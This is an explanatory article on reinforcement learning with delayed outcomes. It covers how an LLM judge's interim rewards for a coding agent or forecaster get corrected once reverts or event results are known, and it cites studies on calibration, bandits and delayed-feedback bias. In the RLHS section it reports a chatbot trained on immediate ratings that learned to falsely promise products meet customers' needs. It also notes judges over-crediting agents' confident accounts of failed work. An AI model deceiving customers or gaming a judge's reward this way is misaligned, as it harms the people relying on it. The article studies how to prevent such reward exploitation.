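# Correcting a judge model's early rewards once the true outcomes are known

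## What an interim judge reward is and what happens when the outcome arrives

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or another model assigns it a number called a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For a sum or a logic puzzle, the reward is available right away because a program can check the answer. For other tasks, the true outcome arrives later. An election forecast resolves on election night, and it takes weeks of use to show whether a software change is sound. A developer who wants to train on such tasks can either wait for the outcome or have a second language model, the judge, score the work immediately. An interim reward is computed from the judge's score and used until the true outcome arrives.

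Some interim rewards will turn out to be wrong after the model has already learned from them. "Correcting the reward" can then mean several things. A mismatch between the judge's reward and the outcome does not always mean that the judge made a mistake, so a correction may not be needed.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, writes a change to a software project. A judge reads the change the same day and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Suppose also that the project merges the change either way, so the verdict affects only the training. Thirty days later, the maintainers have either kept the change, a good outcome, or reverted (undone) it, a bad one. Reverts are common enough to matter. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes in public repositories for 90 days and found that 6.1% of those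 by OpenAI's Codex were reverted, compared with 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by Cognition's agent Devin.

### How a reward changes the policy

The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives a probability to every possible output. For one task, the coding agent could write many different changes, some far more likely than others. Training shifts those probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cycle in which the policy generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. According to another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the algorithm "increases the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns" and lowers it for the rest.

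High compared with what? A common answer for language models comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compared each output with other outputs for the same prompt. The trainer samples a group, scores every member, and computes for each one a group-normalised advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the output's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Say the agent attempts the same task four times and the judge passes the first two attempts, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so σ is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely.

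If the judge had passed all four, every reward would equal the mean and the group would have no effect on the policy. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, for rewards of 0 and 1, σ is exactly the factor that scales the group's update. σ is largest when the rewards are evenly split and zero when they are all the same. A judge that passes nearly everything therefore does harm even when its passes are correct, because it leaves the policy little to learn from.

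The formula also spreads one wrong reward over the whole group. Suppose the second attempt deserved a 0, because the maintainers would revert it. The correct rewards are then 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a σ of about 0.43, and the correct advantages are roughly +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. With the false pass in place, the second attempt got a push in the wrong direction. The first got too little credit, and the other two got too much blame. (A real project would seldom merge four rival attempts at one task, so some of the outcomes needed for this repair never arrive.)

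### What the judge contributes

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model prompted with judging instructions, the task and the work. Some developers train a model specially for judging. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built a small one that scores a unit of a coding agent's work in about a second. Real outcomes in their data were scarce as well as slow. Only 4% of the units had a record of how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged version, and 6% had a record of whether the project merged the code. They used the scores to choose among attempts and to select training examples, but did not test them as a reward for reinforcement learning.

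*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) ran that test on mathematics, where an answer key exists for comparison. After 100 training steps with a judge's score as the reward, accuracy on a set of 500 problems had risen by 4.65 percentage points, compared with 4.75 when the answer key was the reward. Each method did better on one of two smaller sets of contest problems. A judge can therefore replace the answer key quite well, at least over a short run on problems where it can see the full solution.

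Delayed outcomes are a harder case. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which trained a forecasting model on resolved events without a judge, points out that a judge works from the same information as the model it scores. The outcome adds evidence that did not exist when the model made its forecast. A judge's score on day 0 can therefore reflect only what could be inferred about day 30 at that time, however good the judge is.

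### From the first score to the correction

For one change by the coding agent, events run in this order:

- On day 0 the policy writes the change.
- Seconds later the judge passes it, and the trainer stores an interim reward of 1.
- The same day the trainer computes advantages and makes the first policy update. Changes of this kind become slightly more likely.
- Over the following weeks the policy goes on training, on other outputs and other interim rewards.
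- By day 30 the maintainers have kept or reverted the change. This is the resolution, the moment when the outcome becomes known and a program can match it to the earlier output.
- The program compares the outcome with the stored score.
- If the two differ, the developer decides what to correct.

Bad outcomes tend to arrive before good ones. A revert can happen on day 3, but nobody can record "kept for 30 days" before day 30. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) studied follow-up fixes, a milder event than a revert, and found a confirmed fix within 30 days for 4.5% of merged agent changes. Half of the fixes in that period came in the first week. A developer who counts only the known outcomes after ten days will therefore see a worse record than the final one.

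Nobody appears to have published a run of this whole loop with real delays. Existing experiments each test part of it, and it helps to note what each one corrected.

The stored reward is the easiest to correct: the developer overwrites the 1 with a 0. But the policy was already trained on the 1 a month ago, and the correction affects it only if a later training step reads the record. That may never happen. The standard methods learn from recently generated samples, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, and a month-old change came from an earlier version of the policy.

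Correcting the judge changes the rewards of future outputs. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a program to rewrite a judge's prompt until its verdicts better matched whether engineers had landed or abandoned an agent's changes. On 43 recent changes outside the training data, the revised judge passed 18 of the 20 that had landed, up from 12, but caught only one more of the 23 that had been abandoned (12, up from 11). That judge filtered changes before human review, and no policy was trained on its scores. *DeepSeekMath* did retrain its reward model during policy training, because an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed. However, its labels came from checking the answer immediately, so the experiment involved no delay.

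Neither repair changes the policy itself. Each false pass before day 30 made some kind of bad change a little more likely, and that shift stays in the weights until further training reverses it. The damage depends on which outputs got the wrong reward, so a count of wrong rewards is a poor measure of how much the policy has to unlearn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. A wrong reward for an output that the policy almost never produces has a negligible effect. A wrongly low reward for a mediocre output can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. The danger is a wrongly high reward for a poor output that the policy already produces often. The theorems cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, so these categories are a guide, and the sizes of the effects will differ in a real model.

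### Why the judge and the outcome disagree

Suppose the judge passed the change and the maintainers reverted it. The simplest explanation is that the judge missed a fault it could have found in its input. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a judge gives credit for an agent's confident account of work that failed. One experiment by Shahidi and colleagues shows that such errors can account for a good part of the disagreement between judge and outcome. They took 85 coding tasks with hidden tests as the outcome, kept the judge's input fixed and revised only its instructions and passing threshold. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Adjusting the threshold alone produced no such gain. Since the input stayed the same, it must already have contained the evidence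 for the better verdicts. Only 13 of the 85 tasks were failures, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The change may instead have been good but discarded a week after the merge because the team redesigned that part of the program. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that reverts can reflect refactoring or redesign as well as defects, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, treat any later modification of code as neutral for the same reason. Mistakes in the record have much the same effect as this kind of bad luck. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages, which misses code that somebody rewrote without saying so.

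The outcome may also have depended on a fact that existed on day 0 but was missing from the judge's input, such as a hidden test or a step that the agent took and did not report. *trajectory-judge* (2026) isolates this case by comparing a judge that reads only an agent's final reply with one that reads every step. When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge receives the same text for the faulty run and the clean run, so no instruction could help it tell them apart. The judge that read every step told every pair apart. Shahidi and colleagues found something similar when they took away the reference solution that their judge had used for comparison. They gave a second model the judge's input and the true result, and asked it to explain the result from that input. It could not do so for 12 of 13 failed changes, but it could for all 72 successful ones. Of 25 failures that the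 model could not explain, one team of engineers did not call 23 incorrect, and another did not call 22 incorrect. In such cases, the judge needs more information rather than a better prompt.

An outcome was due to luck, rather than to information the judge lacked, if the deciding fact did not yet exist when the judge gave its score. It can be very hard to tell which applies in a single case. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately falsified a quarter of the outcome labels in this setting, their second model set aside 19 of the 21 false failures, but also 20 of the 27 real ones.

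Averages do better than single cases, and a little algebra shows why. Let the judge give a probability s that the maintainers will keep the change, and let y be 1 if they keep it and 0 if they revert it. Let q be the true chance of survival given every fact that existed on day 0. Let p be the share that survives among all changes that look the same to the judge. Then

y − s = (y − q) + (q − p) + (p − s)

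The terms on the right are luck, missing information and the judge's own error, in that order. Over many changes that look alike to the judge, luck and missing information average out to zero, but the judge's error does not. If the judge gives a change 0.9 and the maintainers revert it, the judge may have been entirely right, since one in ten such changes is expected to be reverted. If it gives 0.9 to a hundred changes and the maintainers keep 70, it was wrong on average, because luck alone would rarely move the count more than about six from 90.

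That figure of six assumes that the hundred outcomes are independent. In software they often aren't, because one redesign can remove twenty changes at once. This can have a large effect on conclusions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across repositories. Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of them when they treated every line as independent, but in 3 when they allowed for outcomes being correlated within a repository.

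The missing information averages out only for the policy that produced the data, and training alters the policy. Suppose two kinds of change look identical to the judge, but one of them fails in production. The judge rewards both equally, so the interim reward doesn't steer the policy toward the kind that works. If the kind that fails is easier to write and its share grows, p falls while s stays the same. A judge that was right on average can therefore become wrong on average even though nobody has changed it.

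## Decide whether to wait for the outcome or reward at once

When outcomes take 30 days, a developer can reward the coding agent in four ways. One is to wait and train only on changes that the maintainers have already kept or reverted. The fastest is to train on the judge's scores alone. A compromise is to train on the judge's scores now and correct them as outcomes come in. The developer can also have a model simulate the next 30 days and show the judge the result before it scores the change.

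Waiting for the true outcome keeps the judge's errors out of the policy, but the policy learns slowly. Training on the judge's scores alone is quick, but nobody finds out which errors the policy has picked up. Correcting the rewards later keeps most of the speed, but it requires storing scores, tracking outcomes and training again. Simulating the outcome needs no waiting, but it is only as good as the simulator.

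### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting has worked well for forecasting. Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events. Their model, Qwen3-32B, read only articles from before that date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. A separate model with access to later news then determined the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reward was the log score:

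reward = y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Under the log score, a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.22 if the event happens, and a forecast of 0.3 earns −1.20. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster earns the most on average by giving the true probability. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 earns the most in the long run, although luck still affects the reward for any single forecast.

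Training on 5,120 questions improved the model's forecasts on a separate test of 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. The trained model also beat a version with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

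Every event in this experiment had resolved before training began, so there was no need to wait for outcomes. The training data made up 160 batches of 32 questions. If each batch had needed its own 30-day wait before the next could start, the run would have taken about 13 years.

The shortcut works because an election result doesn't depend on the forecast. A program can grade a new forecast of an old election immediately, and it can grade all four forecasts the model sampled for each question. A new code change has no recorded outcome because the maintainers never saw it, and an archive shows only what happened to old changes. The forecasting results are therefore good evidence that outcomes make good rewards, but weak evidence that waiting for them is practical when training a coding agent.

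Developers can also use each outcome to score several forecasts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches the news and forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The Brier score of their base model, GLM-4.5-Air, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These scores sum over all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2 and can't be compared with the Metaculus figures.) When they trained on the same events with only one date each, the score on the first benchmark fell only to 0.668. The extra dates helped early forecasts most, improving the score by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. However, the 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 independent outcomes, so an unlikely outcome misleads the model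 on every date.

Both teams only subtracted the group mean from each reward, whereas the usual group-normalised advantage also divides by the standard deviation σ. Ye and colleagues proved that this division can distort a probability forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the sampled forecasts are all close to 0.8. Small differences between the forecasts change the log score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. σ is also four times as large when it doesn't happen, so dividing by σ cuts the relative weight of those cases to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05, against 0.8 for the cases where it happens. The model is then trained much as if the true chance were 94%. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the probability scores, but the model's top answer was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked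 only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### Acting on early signals

Outcomes often announce themselves early. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, use the example of an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. One day after a purchase, the shop already knows how far the customer has read. This is a proxy, an early observation that carries information about the outcome. They split the prediction in two:

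P(outcome | book) = Σ P(outcome | proxy) · P(proxy | book)

The sum runs over the possible values of the proxy. Suppose half the buyers of a new book read a third of it on the first day. The shop knows from older books that 60% of such readers finish, compared with 10% of the rest. The estimated share of buyers who will finish the new book is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the shop has this estimate after one day instead of 90.

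Using a proxy instead of waiting for the outcome can greatly reduce regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible predictor. Let D be the delay, counted in predictions, and N the number of items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Mann and colleagues' upper bound on regret grows with D + N when the forecaster uses the proxy. Without it, regret can grow with D × N. For a delay of 1,000 predictions and 50 items, D + N is 1,050 and D × N is 50,000. This gap appears when requests come in bursts, as they do for a popular new book. If items arrive in a stable random mix, a forecaster that waits also gets D + N.

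D counts predictions because calendar time matters little here. A one-week delay is harmless if the shop makes three predictions that week, but harmful if it makes a million. Likewise, for a policy in training, the number of updates before the outcome arrives matters more than the time elapsed.

The proof assumes that the proxy captures everything about the book that is relevant to the outcome. A judge's score would meet that condition only if all changes with the same score survived equally often, and they won't if the judge overlooks a kind of fault. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction for each item, learned from the outcomes as they arrived.

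They tested it on about 8,300 GitHub repositories, predicting whether each would get at least three commits (saved changes) in the next three weeks. The proxy was the number of commits in the first week. When the researchers switched from quiet repositories to busy ones, both forecasters that used the proxy recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the one that waited. After that, the corrected forecaster kept a lower loss than the uncorrected one. In a second test, where the mix of marketplace items was stable, waiting beat the uncorrected proxy, and the corrected proxy did about as well as waiting. A developer who corrects the proxy therefore seems to lose little even when the early signal turns out to be unnecessary.

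### What happens to a learner that never corrects

When a learner acts on its predictions, its choices determine which data it sees next. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues studied this in *Impatient Bandits* (2023), using podcasts on Spotify. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, here new shows, and learns about an option only by choosing it. The reward was the number of days on which a listener returned to the show during the 59 days after first hearing it. The full reward is known only after about two months, but part of it can be observed each day.

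Their algorithm starts with a belief about each show's average reward, based on 200 older shows, and updates it daily. In its simplest form, with a single early signal, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + k · (observed signal − expected signal)

The weight k is large if the signal correlated strongly with the final reward among older shows and there are enough listeners to measure the signal precisely. For example, more listeners than expected might return to a new show on day two. If older shows with the same excess ended up with rewards 1.5 days above average, and random variation among listeners is as large as the real variation between shows, the algorithm raises its estimate by half of that amount, or 0.75 days. The full method does the same for all 59 days at once, using the correlations between them. With enough listeners, eight days of data accounted for half of the variation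 in the shows' true average rewards, and a month accounted for 95%.

The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a value for each show from its current probability distribution for that show's value, then recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows whose values are uncertain sometimes get high draws, so the algorithm keeps trying them.

McDonald and colleagues compared three learners over 180 simulated days, using real listening records for 200 shows. All three used Thompson sampling and differed only in their feedback:

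- One updated its belief every day on the partial results.
- Another looked only at whether the listener came back on day two and ignored everything later.
- The last waited for the complete reward.

The day-two learner did about as well as the daily updater for about a month. Then it stopped improving because it had settled on a few mediocre shows that did well on day two. The learner that waited did badly from the start because it had no outcomes to learn from for the first 60 days.

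Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison in a longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*, and got somewhat different results for the first two months. Until day 60, the waiting learner did about as well as the day-two learner, and the daily updater did much better than the waiting learner. The day-two learner's month of parity with the daily updater in the earlier paper may therefore not be reliable. The waiting learner began to improve once complete rewards came in, but the day-two learner failed to improve later in both papers.

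The comparison fits the coding agent fairly well, with two important differences. The day-two learner resembles a developer who trains on the judge alone, and the daily updater resembles one who corrects the early rewards. First, a day-two return is new evidence, while a judge's score on day 0 is not. Early signs such as a quick revert or a follow-up fix are closer to the podcast data, and a developer should use them where they exist. Second, the bandit computes its estimates from the whole record, so it can drop a bad show as soon as the evidence changes, whereas a language model needs further training to drop a habit. The podcast results therefore probably understate the harm from an early mistake.

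Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the options change. They kept 60 shows available and replaced the oldest with a new one each day, so a new show stayed for 60 days, about as long as its full reward took to arrive. Over 340 days, the waiting learner did no better than the day-two learner, because waiting longer does not help if the task is gone by the time the outcome arrives. The daily updater had less than half the regret of either.

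The early signal was useful only because the algorithm interpreted it using a belief based on older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that belief with an uninformative one, the algorithm that updated daily did about as badly as the one that waited. This is probably the most important result for anyone planning to use an interim reward, because it suggests that the developer needs some known outcomes before training starts, to learn how well a judge's score predicts the true outcome.

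They also give a way to measure that worth. Let V be the amount by which partial results reduce uncertainty about an option's true reward, beyond what the complete outcomes already provide (formally, a conditional mutual information). The main term in their upper bound on regret is multiplied by e^(−V). A useless signal has V = 0 and leaves the bound for waiting unchanged, while a signal with V = 0.7 roughly halves it. V depends on the data and not on the learner, so you can estimate it from old records before any training.

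The final test had real delays. For two months, Spotify ranked one shelf of podcast recommendations for hundreds of millions of users, using either complete rewards alone or partial results as well. Adding partial results raised the number of days people listened per recommendation displayed by over 50% for recently released shows and by 7% for all shows together. The live system ranked shows by estimated value and did not deliberately explore uncertain ones, so the gain came from better estimates. This is good evidence for acting on early results in a recommender, but the experiment did not train a language model.

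*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) shows that immediate rewards can worsen a language model agent's long-term results. In the paper's simulated wholesale business, an agent buys produce for 90 days. If it delivers too little, customers cut their orders weeks later. If its shelves are empty, the sales records don't show what people would have bought. Training on daily scores for restocking single items raised those scores but lowered the 90-day result.

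### Judging with a simulated outcome

The output can also influence an on-the-spot rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot that says so disappoints the customer, while one that falsely promises 8K gets a high rating because the customer rates the purchase they expect to enjoy. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

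Their remedy is to postpone the rating until the rater has seen a simulated consequence. The steps are:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, played by a language model.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. The customer rates the chatbot with that result in view.

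The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This holds only if the world model's input excludes the chatbot's sales talk. Likewise, someone who simulates the outcome of a code change should keep the agent's description of its work out of the simulator's input.

Liang and colleagues scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less for overpaying. After training on immediate ratings, one model had an almost perfect rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, worse than if its customers had bought nothing. Training on ratings given after the simulation lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the true utility to +0.18. Utility still reached +0.12 when the small chatbot model served as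 its own world model, with less accurate simulations.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average true utility of −0.16, compared with 0.43 for those who used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. Their regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, were 0.64 and 0.23. Before they learned what they had bought, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Collecting more of these early ratings would not have helped, because they contained almost no information about which chatbot was better.

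The deciding facts in these tasks already existed when the chatbot gave its advice. Whether each television had 8K was listed in a table that the chatbot could read but the customer couldn't. The simulation revealed these hidden facts, which is much easier than predicting the future. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent is to run the changed program on realistic work and show the judge what happened. The results of simulating a month of maintainers' decisions would be much less certain.

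### A rule for choosing

The judge is worth using when its error is smaller than the noise in the outcomes available so far. Suppose the agent can write two kinds of change, and the maintainers keep 90% of one kind and 80% of the other. The true difference is 0.1. With n independent outcomes for each kind, the observed difference has a variance of (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n, which is 0.25 / n. If the judge's scores put the difference wrong by an amount b, its squared error is b². The outcomes are the better guide once

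n > 0.25 / b²

A judge that scores the two kinds the same has b = 0.1, and it takes more than 25 outcomes of each kind to estimate the difference more accurately. If b is 0.05, it takes more than 100. A single outcome is a worse guide than either judge, and even 25 of each kind would rank the two kinds wrongly about one time in six. Only the judge's errors in the difference matter here, because subtracting the group mean removes an error that is the same for every change, such as scoring them all 0.2 too high.

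The 0.25 is specific to this example. In general it is the sum of the two outcome variances, so the judge remains the better choice for longer when outcomes are noisier. Outcomes that tend to fail together count as fewer than n independent outcomes.

A developer can then decide in this order:

1. Check whether the outcome depends on what the model writes. If it doesn't, as in forecasting, and an archive of resolved cases exists, train on the archive. The rewards are correct and nobody has to wait.
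2. Otherwise, divide the delay by the time between policy updates. With two updates a day and a 30-day delay, 60 updates pass before the first outcome. If the answer is about one or less, wait, because a judge would save almost no time.
3. Compare the delay with how long the task stays the same. If the codebase or the kind of request changes within 30 days, outcomes arrive too late to serve as the main reward, and waiting is a poor choice however accurate they are.
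4. If many updates would pass, have the judge score some work whose outcomes are already known, and estimate b. Where the judge is the better guide, use it now and correct it as outcomes accumulate. A large number of updates before resolution calls for a smaller b, since the policy has more time to exploit an error before anyone sees it.
5. If b is too large, find out what the judge is missing. Facts that already exist can often be brought into view by running the work or simulating its use. If the outcome turns on later events, make fewer updates and wait for more outcomes.
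6. Train on the judge alone only if the outcomes will never arrive, and keep the run short. If outcomes do arrive, ignoring them saves little work and leaves the developer in the position of the day-two learner, with no way to notice that progress has stopped.

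## Store each judgement so that its outcome can be matched later

When the maintainers revert a change three weeks after the agent wrote it, a program has to find the agent's output, the judge's score for it and the version of the policy that wrote it. By then the repository has changed, the developer may have replaced the judge, and the policy has gone through dozens of updates. Nobody can reconstruct most of this information, so the program has to save it on the day the agent writes the change.

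| Save with each output | What fails later without it |
|---|---|
| An identifier that also appears in the outcome record | The program can't match the two. One merge can contain several pieces of the agent's work, so the identifier should point to the piece. |
| The prompt, including the state of the repository | Nobody can run a new judge on the same input, or train the policy on the pair. |
| The full trajectory, meaning every step the agent took and everything its tools returned | The new judge lacks evidence, and the trainer can't tell the policy's own text from text that a tool produced. |
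| The probability the policy gave to each token (word fragment) it wrote | The trainer can't allow for the policy having changed since. |
| Which outputs answered the same prompt, and their rewards | The trainer can't recompute the group-normalised advantage when one reward changes. |
| The judge's version, with its instructions and threshold | The error rates of different judges get mixed together. |
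| The raw score as well as the verdict | Nobody can fit a calibration map. |
| The time of the judgement | A change that has survived looks the same as one that is too young to judge. |
| The expected resolution date | The program doesn't know when to look, or when the absence of a revert counts as a good outcome. |
| Whether the judge's verdict blocked the output, and who saw the verdict | Nobody can tell which outcomes the judge itself prevented or altered. |

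Token probabilities are the easiest item to forget when storing a judgement. To learn from an old output, a trainer usually divides the output's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights stored trajectories by this ratio and lowers their priority with age, because they become less useful as the policy changes.

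Saving a pointer instead of the content is another common mistake. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that learns which news article to show each reader. The paper also reports on systems that stored a reference to a database entry that another process later updated, so the learner trained on different information from what the system had used to decide. Other logs kept only an editor's override and lost the algorithm's choice. An agent's original change can be lost in the same way when a maintainer edits it before merging, so the program should keep both versions.

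### A working system with a one-day delay

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training system that stores forecasts and rewards them when the events resolve. It runs on a daily cycle:

1. At 20:00 the system issues 500 yes-or-no questions about events that should resolve the next day. The agent searches the web and gives a probability p, four times for each question.
2. The system stores the question, the time, every search and its results, the forecast, and the time at which to look up the answer.
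3. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for each source website try to fetch the outcomes.
4. Where they find one, the system writes the outcome z (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and the reward −(p − z)² into the stored trajectory. This step is called backfilling.
5. The trainer updates the policy on the completed trajectories.

An agent that forecasts a probability of 0.8 receives a reward of −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, but not until a day after it makes the forecast.

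Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time, because some websites published late and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard these questions after one attempt, which wastes roughly 700 of the 2,000 trajectories each day. They acknowledge the waste, and for a separate daily benchmark they wait two days instead of one so that more questions resolve. Keeping the questions open and trying again would clearly be better. Discarding them also biases the data if the chance of finding an answer depends on what the answer is. It probably does for postponed events, since the answer is "no" when an event is postponed past its deadline.

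The schedule also makes every trajectory slightly stale. The agent answers new questions at 20:00, and at 20:30 the trainer updates it on the previous day's questions. By the time the new outcomes arrive, the policy has therefore gone through one round of training since it wrote those answers. With a single pass through the data, a round is about 10 gradient steps if each batch holds 32 questions, or about 40 if it holds 32 trajectories.

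Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested the starting model and all eight daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. The gains covered most subject areas and carried over to multiple-choice and numerical questions. This is good evidence that backfilled rewards can train a policy after a one-day delay. But the system gives no interim reward, so the experiment had no early rewards to correct. It also had no comparison run on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much the staleness hurt performance.

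At two updates a day, the coding agent's trajectories would be much older, by 60 updates. Experiments with immediate rewards suggest that age makes trajectories less useful, but not useless. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates on each batch of outputs from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested up to 1,024 updates. At that number, limiting the probability ratio to the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept accuracy lower, while a range of 0 to 5 restored strong early learning. The updates that destabilised training were mainly those that lowered the probability of outputs the current policy would hardly ever write. A trainer can identify these updates only if it has the old probabilities.

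### Why the first outcomes mislead

Suppose the agent writes 100 changes, 60 good and 40 bad, where a change counts as good only if it is still there on day 30. The maintainers revert 20 of the bad changes by day 7 and the other 20 by day 30. On day 7, the resolved set contains only the first 20 bad changes, so the share of good changes appears to be 0%. If a developer counts the 80 unresolved changes as good, the share appears to be 80%, although it is actually 60%.

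In a resolved set like this, the developer can find bad changes that the judge passed but not good changes that it failed. The developer would conclude that the judge is too lenient, whatever its real errors are. Waiting a few months doesn't fix the problem, because new changes keep arriving and the only ones under 30 days old that have resolved are bad. Changes under 30 days old are also the most informative about the current policy.

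*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows that when the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the resolved set is smaller but still representative. Bias arises when one kind of outcome arrives sooner. In the example, a change that has survived for seven days has a 75% chance of being good (60 out of 80), up from 60% on day 0, so the delay is also evidence about the outcome.

Forecasting questions have the same fault. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. "No" could be confirmed when she died, but "yes" could not be confirmed before 2026, so if the question appears in a collection of questions resolved by 2025, its answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. The paper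 proposes keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date.

### Remedies and what they assume

Researchers in online advertising have developed several remedies for this problem. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product hours or weeks later, so nobody can confirm the absence of a purchase until the waiting period ends. For the coding agent, a revert corresponds to the purchase.

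*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a method that labels every click "no purchase" at once and adds a second copy labelled "purchase" if the user later buys. With the 100 changes, this method would leave 100 records marked good and 40 marked bad, so the share of good changes would be 71% even after every outcome had arrived. Trainers who use it also need to correct for the double counting. It would be simpler for the coding agent to keep one record per change, with separate fields for the interim reward and the outcome.

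The simplest unbiased remedy is a fixed window. A change enters the resolved set only when it is 30 days old, even if the maintainers reverted it on day 3. Agarwal and colleagues' service likewise holds every decision for a set time, ten minutes on the MSN news page, and assigns a default reward if no click arrives. Without the wait, the service would temporarily favour clickbait because people click on it quickly.

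A fixed window works well only if few outcomes arrive after it closes and old cases still resemble new ones. In advertising data that Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) analysed in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, 13% of purchases came more than two weeks after the click. Shortening the window mislabels more purchases, but lengthening it means the model trains on out-of-date campaigns.

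Another remedy is to model the delay. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) added a second model that predicts how long a purchase takes. Roughly, a case that has waited longer than the predicted delay counts as "no purchase", and before then it is too early to tell. The method assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, a smooth curve with no daily rhythm, but Yasui and colleagues found a clear 24-hour cycle in real delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) reports that delays also differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard curve. Reverts probably follow working weeks and release dates, so an exponential curve would fit them poorly too.

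Splitting the waiting period into shorter windows avoids choosing a curve. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, estimate for each window the chance that a purchase occurs in it, given that none has occurred before. In the coding example, the maintainers revert 20 of 100 changes in the first week and 20 of the remaining 80 by day 30. The chance of survival is

(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

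The first factor needs only changes that are a week old, so it stays up to date, while the second comes from older ones. The method did about as well as Yasui and colleagues' weighting method. However, it includes a purchase as soon as it occurs but a non-purchase only when the window closes, which reintroduces some early-resolution bias. Waiting for the window to close in both cases removes this bias.

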